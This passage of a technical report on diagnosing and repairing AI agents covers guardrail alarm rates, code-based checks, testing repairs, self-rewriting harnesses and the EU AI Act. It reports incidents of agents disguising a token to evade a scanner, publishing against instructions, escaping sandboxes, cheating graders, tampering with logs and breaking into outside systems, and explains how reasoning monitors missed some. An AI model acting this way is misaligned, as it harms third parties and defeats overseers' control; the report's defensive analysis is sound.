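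| The check blocked the action, but a similar one went through later | Both would have done the same harm | The agent got around the check | The other route |
| The check raised an alarm, but the run continued | The alarm was justified | Nobody acted on it | The procedure for responding |

False alarms are easy to find because every block leaves a log entry that someone can review. An action that the guardrail should have blocked but didn't looks like any other successful action, so teams often learn about it only from the harm it does.

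Nian and colleagues note that existing tools for blocking actions typically don't support proving later that a run followed the rules. A guardrail should therefore also log the data and the version of the rule behind each decision.

### Why narrowing a check can beat lowering its threshold

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about 9.5 true alarms (0.95 × 10) and 500 false ones (0.005 × 99,990), so about 2% of its alarms are correct. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes 17 hours.

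The company could change the threshold, the score above which the classifier raises an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more harmful actions, and a lower one does the opposite. Or the company could run the classifier only on high-impact actions, such as payments, deletions and changes to access rights. Suppose there are 2,000 of these a day, including all 10 of the day's harmful actions. For the table, suppose also that a lower threshold would catch 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones.

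| Check | True alarms per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| All actions, original threshold | 9.5 | 500 |
| All actions, lower threshold | 9.9 | 2,000 |
| High-impact actions, original threshold | 9.5 | 10 |
| High-impact actions, lower threshold | 9.9 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold for all actions adds 1,500 false alarms a day and catches one more harmful action every two and a half days. Narrowing the check removes 490 false alarms and catches as many harmful actions as before. The company can then lower the threshold too, and still have more true alarms and far fewer false ones than it started with.

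Narrowing also makes it easier to find what the classifier missed. At the original threshold, one harmful action gets through every two days. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen allowed actions a day would find one about every 200 days, or about every four days if she chose them only from the high-impact actions.

The classifier may do worse on high-impact actions, because a legitimate payment looks more like a fraudulent one than a calendar search does. But even if it wrongly flagged 5% of these actions, it would raise only about 100 false alarms a day.

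A bigger risk is that the selection leaves out a harmful action. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The selection had missed some runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Scanning everything with a simple check first and reviewing only what it flags reduces the work without anyone having to guess beforehand which runs matter.

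The same arithmetic applies to rule-based checks that run before each tool call. Aegis, the firewall that Nian and colleagues tested, had a 1.2% false-alarm rate, which would produce about 1,200 false alarms in 100,000 actions. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test, but a firewall that misses 6% of such attacks would still do so about one time in twenty (0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05). Since Aegis adds so little delay, its main drawback is likely to be false alarms and the time people spend reviewing them.

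### Moving the refund date check into code

In Variant B, the model applied the limit for unopened goods to an opened headset. Rewording the policy might make this mistake rarer. But comparing two dates doesn't require a language model, so the shop can add a fixed rule to the code that handles payment requests:

1. Read the delivery date and the condition of the goods from the order database.
2. Read the current limit for goods in that condition from the policy store.
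3. Count the days between the delivery and the customer's request.
4. If the count is above the limit, reject the payment and tell the agent why.

For the headset, the count is 21 days and the limit is 14, so the code rejects the payment. The model can still write "Day 21 is within the 30-day limit", but that sentence no longer affects the payment.

This works only if the code gets its data independently of the model. If the agent supplies the condition of the goods and mistakenly enters "unopened", the code will apply the 30-day limit and repeat the model's error. The code also needs the right date. If a customer writes on day 13 and the agent handles the case on day 15, a rule that uses today's date will block a refund that is due. The shop may also want to send unusual cases, such as faulty goods, to a person instead of rejecting them.

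The rule would not stop the wrong refund in Variant A, because the code would read the same outdated limit from the policy store. Writing "14 days" into the code would stop it, but the shop would then have to update the limit in two places whenever its policy changed. In Variant C, both payment requests would pass the date check, so the shop needs another rule that limits total refunds on an order to the price paid.

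Fixed checks can also limit automatic repairs, as ANNEAL's two vetoes do for edits to its graph.

### Checking the whole run instead of single actions

A rule about one payment can't catch harm that results from several permitted steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for long periods, which the company was testing internally. In one case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access token to retrieve other systems' private solutions to its task. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner.

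In another case, the model published its results on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, so any later improvement may not be due to the monitor alone.

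Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low severity, but it gives no figures. One missed action was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage only because it timed out, so "low severity" seems to describe the result rather than the risk. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

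### Alarms that didn't stop the run

In the Hugging Face incident, people saw warnings but let the work continue. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment through a service that supplied software packages, and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report reconstructs the sequence:

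- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the package service as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started blocking the weaknesses it had found.
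- **7 July:** The tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again the next day.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19–20 July:** A new alarm led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the break-in.

The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. It was justified, so changing the detector's threshold would not have helped. The repair of 5 July closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents found another within two days of the rebuilt service going online. According to the report, the leaders handling that response didn't know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

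Other guardrails weren't running at all. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also had monitors that read models' written reasoning but hadn't applied them to these tests, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI tuned the monitoring used in its investigation to this kind of behaviour. If the current monitor includes that tuning, it may be slower to detect new kinds of behaviour.

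OpenAI has made or begun these changes:

| Component | Change |
|---|---|
| Network | Allow outgoing traffic only to approved destinations, and prevent high-risk work from reaching the open internet through other services |
| Credentials | Remove the package-service credential that many agents shared |
| Isolation | Run high-risk code in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls |
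| Monitoring | Monitor written reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response | After the most severe alarms, pause the activity unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

Under the 30-minute rule, the activity now stops if staff remain unsure, which reverses the decision of 27 June. This will sometimes interrupt harmless experiments, but OpenAI limits these interruptions by applying the rule only to the most severe alarms.

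OpenAI also blocked the cybersecurity test from running and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model that was mainly responsible. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

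Some of the evidence comes from three outside investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days: two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours, the agents developed a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says it observed attempts to alter the record of tool use, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

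Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7–13 July, while Redwood Research's web version (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes late May, so the account of the earliest warning comes mainly from OpenAI.

### When the environment is the only guardrail

Anthropic's incidents began with a network misconfiguration that left the internet connection open in tests built by an outside partner. According to the transcripts, the prompts had told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

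Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and set new requirements for partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

Partners now have to verify the network settings before every test and state the limits in the prompt as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems it reached were real.

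Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it can't. OpenAI's figures support this advice. The test behind the Hugging Face incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, the tests and most of the training had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or an updated classifier.

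In a separate review of its training environments, Anthropic found that people had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Teams should also log who dismissed a warning and why, so they can tell whether the detector raised a false alarm or someone dismissed a correct warning.

### Monitors that rely on the agent's own account

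Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had first disclosed. Its new live classifiers caught this behaviour reliably, although the company built them after the incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

New monitors that read the model's written reasoning after a run missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, so the monitor classified the run as causing no real harm.

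The shop's original guardrail has the same weakness. A rule that checks the network destination or the delivery date doesn't depend on what the model writes. Monitors that read reasoning are still useful in cases like the disguised token, where the scanner failed but the model described what it was doing. A team can therefore raise an alarm when the reasoning is incriminating, but it shouldn't cancel an alarm because the model wrote that the action was harmless.

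## How does a team know that a repair worked?

Suppose the shop's refund agent makes the mistake from Variant B, applying the 30-day limit for unopened goods to opened ones, in 4% of late requests for opened goods. The shop rewords the policy text and runs the failed case again, and the agent correctly refuses the refund. The agent would have got this case right 96% of the time with the old wording too, so the single correct run is almost no evidence that the new wording helped.

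A better test follows the order that software teams use for releases:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** Run the old version on the failed case and similar ones to learn how often the fault appears and what triggers it. The team may first have to restore the original data.
2. **Turn it into a test.** Save the inputs, connect a dummy payment service, and check whether it receives a payment request. The agent's own report isn't enough.
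3. **Apply the change**, and change nothing else at the same time.
4. **Test the same fault in new wording.**
5. **Run the tasks that used to pass.**
6. **Release to a small share of traffic.**
7. **Keep a way back** to the previous version.

Step 4 matters because a repair can pass a test even if it fixes only the case tested. If the only test is a refund request for a headset on day 21, a prompt that bans late refunds for headsets will pass, but the agent may still refund an opened camera. The shop should vary the product, the date and the phrasing, and include customers who write "I only tried it once" instead of "opened". Step 5 has to include refunds that are due, because otherwise an agent that refuses every refund would pass.

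### How many clean runs are enough?

If the fault appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row without any repair is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 4% of runs, a team would still see 25 clean runs in a row 36% of the time even if the repair did nothing (0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.36). The team needs 74 clean runs to bring that probability below 5% (0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 0.049).

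| Fault rate before the repair | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 4% | 74 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For rare faults, the number of clean runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate p, so reproducing the failure more reliably saves a lot of testing. If the shop discovers that the fault appears in 40% of requests that describe the goods as "like new", it can test the repair on those requests with 6 clean runs, though this would test the repair only for that trigger.

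A run of 74 clean results doesn't prove that the fault is gone. A repair that only halved the fault rate to 2% would pass the same test 22% of the time. The original 4% is also an estimate. If it comes from 4 faults in 100 runs, the true rate could be between about 1% and 10%. If it were 2%, the shop would need 149 clean runs.

If the fault appears once in the 74 runs, the chance of a result at least that good without any repair is 20%. The shop would need 117 runs with no more than one fault to bring that chance below 5%. It should choose the number of runs in advance, because a team that keeps testing until it likes the result will often get a good result by luck.

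Fixed code needs fewer agent runs to test, because the shop can test a date check in front of the payment tool directly, with deliveries 13, 14 and 15 days before the request. The shop still has to run the agent to see how the model reacts when the check rejects a payment.

### Did the fault return, and did the task succeed?

A team can count how often the old fault returns to check whether the repair removed it, or how often the agent completes its tasks to check whether it now does its job better. The two measures can give different results. In the ANNEAL tests, the Reflexion agent completed 98% of orders, although the old fault returned in 72% of the later tasks that could trigger it.

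In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) studied an agent that fixed bugs in two Python projects, using Gemini 3.8 Flash and a deliberately simple harness. The agent sometimes declared a task finished without changing any code or testing its change. Shah and Kathrotia tried three repairs: a written rule against finishing this way, a rewrite of all four harness files at once, and edits to one file at a time, each of which had to pass a validation check.

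| Harness | Solved, of 40 tasks | Finished without a tested change, of 20 | Tokens per task | Solved with a stronger model, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 115,000 | 4 |
| Written rule | 1 | 6 | 61,000 | 6 |
| Full rewrite | 17 | 1 | 452,000 | 12 |
| One file at a time | 16 | 0 | 47,000 | 15 |

The written rule addressed the right fault, but the fault became more frequent. The numbers are small, so the rule may not have caused the increase, but it didn't solve the problem. The file-by-file version used code to block the exit, and the fault did not occur in these 20 runs.

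If recurrence falls but task success doesn't, the repair may have exposed another fault behind the first.

### A better average can hide new failures

A change that fixes some tasks can break others. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) therefore treats each version of an agent as a software release. A language model reads the traces of failed tasks and describes the symptoms without seeing the agent's prompts or code. Scripts count the symptoms, and AgentDevel produces one release candidate, which may change prompts, code or the software around the tools. Before accepting the candidate, AgentDevel compares it with the old version task by task, counting fixes (tasks that went from failing to passing) and regressions (tasks that went from passing to failing).

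On a tool-use benchmark, AgentDevel accepted the first round's candidate, which fixed 38 tasks and broke 4. In a later round, it rejected a candidate that fixed 42 tasks and broke 28, despite the net gain of 14.

Zhang also ran the system on web tasks without this check. Regressions rose from 18 to 95, or from 3.1% to 14.8% of previously passing tasks. The final test score was slightly higher without the check, at 35.0% against 34.2%, so a team that looked only at the average would have preferred the version with more regressions.

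AgentDevel uses the same tasks to guide its edits and to accept them. With the check on, the final agent passed 78.5% of these development tasks but only 34.2% of the test tasks. The test tasks may have been harder, but a gap that large suggests many of the fixes didn't carry over to them.

Random variation also causes some apparent regressions. If 200 tasks each succeed 95% of the time, about 10 that passed once will fail on a rerun of the unchanged agent. Before blaming the repair for new failures, a team should run the old version twice and count the tasks that pass the first time but fail the second.

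### How self-rewriting harnesses decide what to keep

Some systems automate the cycle of finding a weakness, editing the harness and testing the edit. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Harness* (2026), the model that runs the agent also proposes edits to its own harness. The system divides the tasks into two groups and shows the model failures from only one of them. It accepts an edit if the number of passes rises in at least one group and falls in neither.

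Both groups improved in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AppWorld's simulated apps, where GLM-5 went from 41.1% to 77.8% on the hidden tasks. That gain is too large to be noise, although the initial harness was minimal and left plenty of room for improvement. The smallest gain on hidden tasks, from 48.5% to 50.0%, was one extra success in 66 attempts.

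The scores on the hidden group aren't an independent final test, because they were used in deciding which edits to keep, even though the model was not shown failures from that group. The rule would also pass about one in four edits that have no effect, because each group's comparison for such an edit is close to a coin toss.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, try to prevent this. RRSI (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement) reruns the unchanged harness before the search begins, to measure how much its score varies. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, two evaluations of the same harness could differ by 3 passes in 178 attempts. The system then applies several controls:

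- It rejects a candidate whose score is below the best so far by more than this noise.
- A language model reads each edit before the test and rejects any that mention specific tasks or answers.
- A candidate may combine three or four edits at first but only one by the end, so that the system can tell which edit helped.
- An edit that uses more tokens must raise the score enough to justify them. In the tests on office work, a one-point gain allowed up to 45% more tokens.
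- Parts that haven't produced a gain in recent rounds become candidates for removal.

Xia and colleagues ran the search on legal tasks, then tested the harness on held-out legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | Held-out legal tasks | Other benchmarks, average | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
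| Search without the controls | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The uncontrolled search gained 3.4 points on its own tasks but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks, while RRSI gained 1.1 points on its own tasks and 3.9 on the others. The two differed little on the held-out legal tasks. If the shop tests a repair only on a randomly chosen fifth of its old refund cases, it may therefore not notice that the repair works only for cases like those. It should also test the repair on new products and kinds of request that played no part in making it.

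### Where the gains come from

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much of such gains is overfitting, meaning improvement that depends on peculiarities of the test tasks. They compare four scores: the original harness (S₀), the original with as much computation as the new one uses (S₀⁺), the new harness (S₁), and the new harness with its detected shortcuts switched off (S₁⁻). The gain then splits into three parts:

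- Extra computation = S₀⁺ − S₀
- Overfitting = S₁ − S₁⁻
- Remainder = S₁⁻ − S₀⁺

An AI agent looks for the shortcuts, and a person reviews its proposals. In 21 settings with a significant gain on the search tasks, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. In one extreme case, a harness for simulated household tasks contained a table of where 47 kinds of object usually are, and it completed every task in the search set without calling the language model.

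Five of the 21 new harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. For two of these, the audit had found no overfitting and had attributed the whole gain to the remainder. As Ding and colleagues acknowledge, the remainder is therefore only an upper limit on real improvement.

A team can compare the repaired system with the original system given extra computation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave each method a budget of five rounds or attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Without unit tests to guide the search, automatically generated harnesses averaged 67.4% over three models, about the same as the original harness's 68.2%. Running the original five times and letting the model choose its best attempt gave 72.3%. In long games, however, automatic search beat repeated refinement with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3.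 Repeated attempts also can't replace a repair in tasks where each attempt sends a payment.

The size of an edit also matters. Shah and Kathrotia argue that full rewrites break because parts of a harness depend on each other. For example, a new filter that shortens tool output may remove the error details that a new completion check needs. Their results support only part of this argument. The full rewrite solved one more task than the file-by-file version with the model used in the search, but used almost ten times as many tokens and solved three fewer tasks with the stronger model. The validation check used only eight tasks, so it could easily have accepted a bad edit or rejected a good one.

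### Releasing the repair and going back

Test cases never cover everything customers write, so the shop should first send a small share of real requests to the new version. Suppose it receives 200 late requests for opened goods a day. If it sends 5% of them to the new version, that version handles 10 a day, and 74 runs take more than a week. During that time, the old version continues to pay about 8 wrong refunds a day. If the shop sends 25%, the same test takes a day and a half, but a bad repair would affect five times as many customers a day. A repair that the shop can easily reverse can therefore start with a larger share.

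The shop should assign customers at random and compare both versions over the same days, since last week's requests may have been easier. Someone also has to check the outcomes independently, because real requests don't come with correct answers.

With a small release, a team can detect serious damage but not a slight decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in task success from 80% to 77% at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs roughly 3,000 runs of each version, so it should continue monitoring after the full release.

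A team can easily undo a repair only if it versions everything together. If a repair renames a tool's field from "user" to "customer_id" and the team restores only the old prompt, the prompt and the tool will no longer match. One release number should cover the model version, prompts, tools, control code, guardrails and the state of the knowledge graph, and each run should stay on one release until it ends. The record of each change should include the failure that prompted it, the test results and who approved it.

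When staff edit a knowledge graph every day, the team needs a way to reverse a single edit without restoring an old copy of the graph. The provider may also have retired the old model, in which case the team can't restore the complete earlier system.

When an agent edits its own harness, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach and preventing edits from giving it broader permissions. Otherwise an edit could pass the tests by weakening them.

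### When a repair is a "substantial modification"

For some systems, a repair can also have legal consequences. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose.

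A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43. Under Article 25, a company that makes such a modification to someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants generally is. The table gives plausible readings of how the definition of a substantial modification applies to the applicant-ranking agent, assuming that the provider hadn't planned the change, but the law isn't settled.

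| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Reword an unclear error message | Not substantial, if the agent still meets the requirements |
| Correct an outdated qualification in the knowledge graph | Usually not substantial |
| Stop logging tool returns | Substantial if the logs no longer meet the Act's requirements |
| Remove a recruiter's approval before a rejection | Probably substantial, because it weakens human oversight |
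| Replace the model | Depends on whether it affects accuracy, robustness or another requirement |
| Use the agent to choose employees for dismissal | Substantial, because the purpose has changed |

The definition doesn't depend on whether the weights or the harness changed, so editing one line of a prompt could count while retraining the model might not. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying these rules.

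A provider can reduce the uncertainty by planning for repairs in the initial assessment. It could specify, for example, that staff may correct graph entries from a named source if the new version passes a fixed set of tests. A general promise to "improve the agent over time" would give an auditor little to check a particular change against.

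## When is repairing the surroundings right, and when must the model be retrained?

None of the repairs described so far change the model's weights. A team that rents a closed model usually can't change them, but the company that made the model can, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model. A team that can't retrain the model still needs to find out early if no outside repair will get rid of a fault, so that it can switch models or take the task away from the agent.

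### Reasons for repairing the surroundings

There are six common reasons for repairing the surroundings instead of retraining the model: it requires no access to the weights, costs less, produces results sooner, is reversible, lets a reviewer read the change, and has fewer side effects. Some of these reasons are stronger than others.

Lack of access only limits what a team can do. It isn't evidence that an outside repair will work.

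The evidence on cost and speed is better. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the surroundings as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the model as slower but more stable. In *ECDYSIS*, Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026) automatically repaired the harness of two simulated customer-service agents. One repair cost $2.61 in model calls and took 73 minutes, and the other cost $5.76 and took 23 minutes. But instructions added to the prompt also raise the cost of every later run, because the model processes them again on each call. A model trained to follow the same rules doesn't need them in its prompt. If a team adds 2,000 tokens of rules, a run with 200 model calls processes 400,000 extra tokens.

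Reversibility is a weaker reason to repair the surroundings than it seems, because teams can also undo retraining. A company that holds the weights can restore the old file, and many teams train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights that they can remove. A better reason is that a team can delete a single bad rule from a prompt and keep the rest, which it can't do with a single lesson from a training run.

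Reading a changed prompt doesn't reliably show a reviewer what the model will do with it. Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code were easy to understand, but they lowered its coding performance. Code is easier to review in this respect because a date check, for example, does the same thing every time.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (2025), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, compares rewriting prompts with changing weights. The method runs a system on some tasks and collects the traces, including reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. A language model reads the traces, describes what went wrong and proposes a new prompt, which GEPA tests. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts with different strengths and combines what worked in each.

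The comparison method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same task several times, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts scoring above the group's average more likely. GEPA learned much faster than GRPO and finished with a substantially higher score, although GRPO had 24,000 attempts to learn from. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%.

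A likely reason is that GEPA learns more from each attempt. GRPO uses only a score, while GEPA uses the whole trace, which may include the error message that explains the failure. This matters to a shop that has 40 wrong refunds to learn from and no budget for 24,000 practice runs.

The result doesn't show that prompts can replace training in general. A prompt can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't use. It is much less likely to help if the model can't do the task under any instructions.

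### Side effects of changing weights

A model uses the same weights for all its tasks. If the shop fine-tunes its model on 500 refund cases to make it stricter about dates, the model may also become stricter about exchanges or lost parcels. Nobody could tell this from the weight file, so the shop would have to repeat all its tests. A date check in front of the payment tool, however, affects only payments.

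Researchers can also edit a single fact in the weights. They calculate a small change to selected weights so that the model completes "The refund period for opened goods is" with "14 days". The edit has to work when a customer words the question differently. The model also has to conclude that day 21 is too late for a refund on opened goods, while still giving 30 days for unopened goods. The shop can check this only by asking the model many questions.

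For a refund policy, weight editing would be the wrong repair even if it worked perfectly. The agent would still retrieve the old "30 days" rule from the policy store, which would conflict with the "14 days" in the model's weights. The next policy change would require another edit. The shop also couldn't search forward from the edited fact to the decisions that relied on it, because the log couldn't show which ones did.

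Outside repairs have side effects as well, and they can be just as hard to notice.

### Repairing the harness or accommodating the model

Cui and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change to a harness. A harness-level repair corrects an actual defect, such as a misleading message. A model-specific accommodation compensates for a weakness of the model in use. An accommodation can be useful and may even help on other tasks, but it can also restrict a better model without that weakness.

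In one of their examples, a customer returned an item without saying where the money should go, and the agent chose a gift card instead of the original payment method. An automatic repair system then blocked refunds to anything but the original payment method. This prevented the error but also removed a legitimate option, because the shop's policy allows gift-card refunds when a customer asks for one.

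In another case, a harness message indicated that the agent could still cancel an order after changing the items, but the cancellation tool rejected all such requests. Correcting the message was a true harness repair, because the message was wrong regardless of which model the agent used.

Cui and colleagues' system, Ecdysis, tries to favour true repairs. It groups failures from different tasks and gives priority to patterns that appear in at least two of them. One language model then plays several roles to discuss each group. An analyst proposes a change, and a critic checks whether it would do harm, such as blocking legitimate behaviour. An engineer keeps track of disagreements, and a moderator writes the final instructions for a coding agent.

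The researchers compared this with patching after each individual failure and with grouping failures but skipping the discussion. They based all the repairs on the failures of one small model, Qwen3-8B, then tested the repaired harnesses on new tasks with that model and four others. They classified the changes themselves, by majority vote among five people.

| Method | Changes that accommodated the model | Average accuracy on new tasks |
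|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | – | 60.2% |
| A patch after each failure | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| Grouped failures, no discussion | 75.6% | 64.6% |
| Grouped failures with discussion | 45.5% | 69.6% |

Patching after each failure left the harness slightly worse than before. Accuracy fell most on airline tasks with Qwen3-8B, the model whose failures had guided the patches. It dropped from 55% to 35%, whereas Ecdysis raised it to 60%. The system accepted a new version only if it raised the score on the training tasks, so the decline did not show up in that score.

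In the table, grouping without discussion produced the most accommodations but still outperformed patching after each failure, so something besides the share of accommodations must matter. The counts are probably small, since 75.6% fits 31 changes out of 41.

Recurrence is therefore a useful first filter but not a diagnosis. A weak model can make the same mistake on every task.

### Patches that pile up

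According to Shah and Kathrotia, a system that adds a rule after each bad run can't distinguish a random error from a systematic fault, so it writes rules for problems that may never recur. The instruction file grows, and some of its rules eventually contradict each other. Tools can accumulate in the same way, until the agent does worse than it would with a simple command line.

The refund agent could quickly accumulate conflicting rules. Somebody might add "Always check the delivery date before replying" after one case and "Reply to angry customers immediately" after another. Each rule seems sensible on its own, but an angry customer with a late request triggers both.

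Shah and Kathrotia recommend adding a rule only after a fault recurs, removing rules that don't help, and preferring short prohibitions to step-by-step procedures, which make an agent rigid when a task doesn't fit them. If a small model loses track of its work or repeats failed commands, they advise putting the correction in code, because adding more rules to the prompt often causes regressions.

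This advice limits the clutter but doesn't remove the model's weakness. A team that keeps patching the same weakness in new places should count all of those patches against keeping the model.

### Model, harness or pairing?

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of four general-purpose harnesses and four models on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover software, command-line work, customer service, long-term planning, office work and the use of prepared skills. They left one model out of two benchmarks because it can't read images. The study produced 52,168 runs, including some additional tests.

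The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on a set of 45 software problems, over four attempts.

| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

Kimi solves more than four times as many problems in OpenCode as in Codex CLI, so a team that tried only Codex CLI would conclude that the model is weak. A team that tried only DeepSeek would miss the harness's effect, because changing the harness hardly affects that model's results.

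Codex CLI was the best of the four harnesses for every model on the long-term planning tasks, so it isn't simply a bad harness. On these tasks, Kimi scored 27.7% in OpenCode and 54.0% in Codex CLI. MiniMax scored 87.0% in Codex CLI and at most 24.0% in the other three.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much a pairing differs from what its two parts would predict. They used the valid completion rate, the share of runs that end normally and leave a result that the benchmark can grade, whether or not it is correct. For model m and harness h, the difference is:

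Δ = v(m,h) − v(m) − v(h) + v

Here v(m,h) is the pair's rate, v(m) is the model's average over all harnesses, v(h) is the harness's average over all models, and v is the overall average. Suppose a model averages 80%, a harness averages 70% and the overall average is 75%. The pair's expected rate is 80 + 70 − 75 = 75%. If the pair reaches only 60%, Δ is 60 − 75 = −15 points, a loss that neither part's average explains.

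For Kimi in Codex CLI, Δ was −17.6 points on the software problems and +14.4 on the planning tasks. The average over all six benchmarks was +0.1, so a team that looked only at the average would have seen no problem with this pairing.

A normal ending also doesn't show that the agent did the task well. On the office tasks, Kimi in Codex CLI ended normally in all 400 attempts but scored only 12 out of 100. In OpenCode it ended normally in 88% of attempts and scored 70. The researchers found attempts in which Kimi's reasoning announced an action but no action or message followed. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI, where Kimi also scored 12, in 6.8% in Codex CLI, and in none in the other two harnesses. It cannot explain most of the gap in scores, because within both Pi CLI and Codex CLI the affected attempts scored less than 1.3 points below the others.

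The study shows how often the pairing of model and harness matters, but it doesn't establish what went wrong in any particular run. The researchers swapped each harness as a whole, including its prompts, tools and control flow. Still, the method is practical for a team with an unexplained failure, which can run the same tasks with a second model and a second harness before blaming either the model or the harness.

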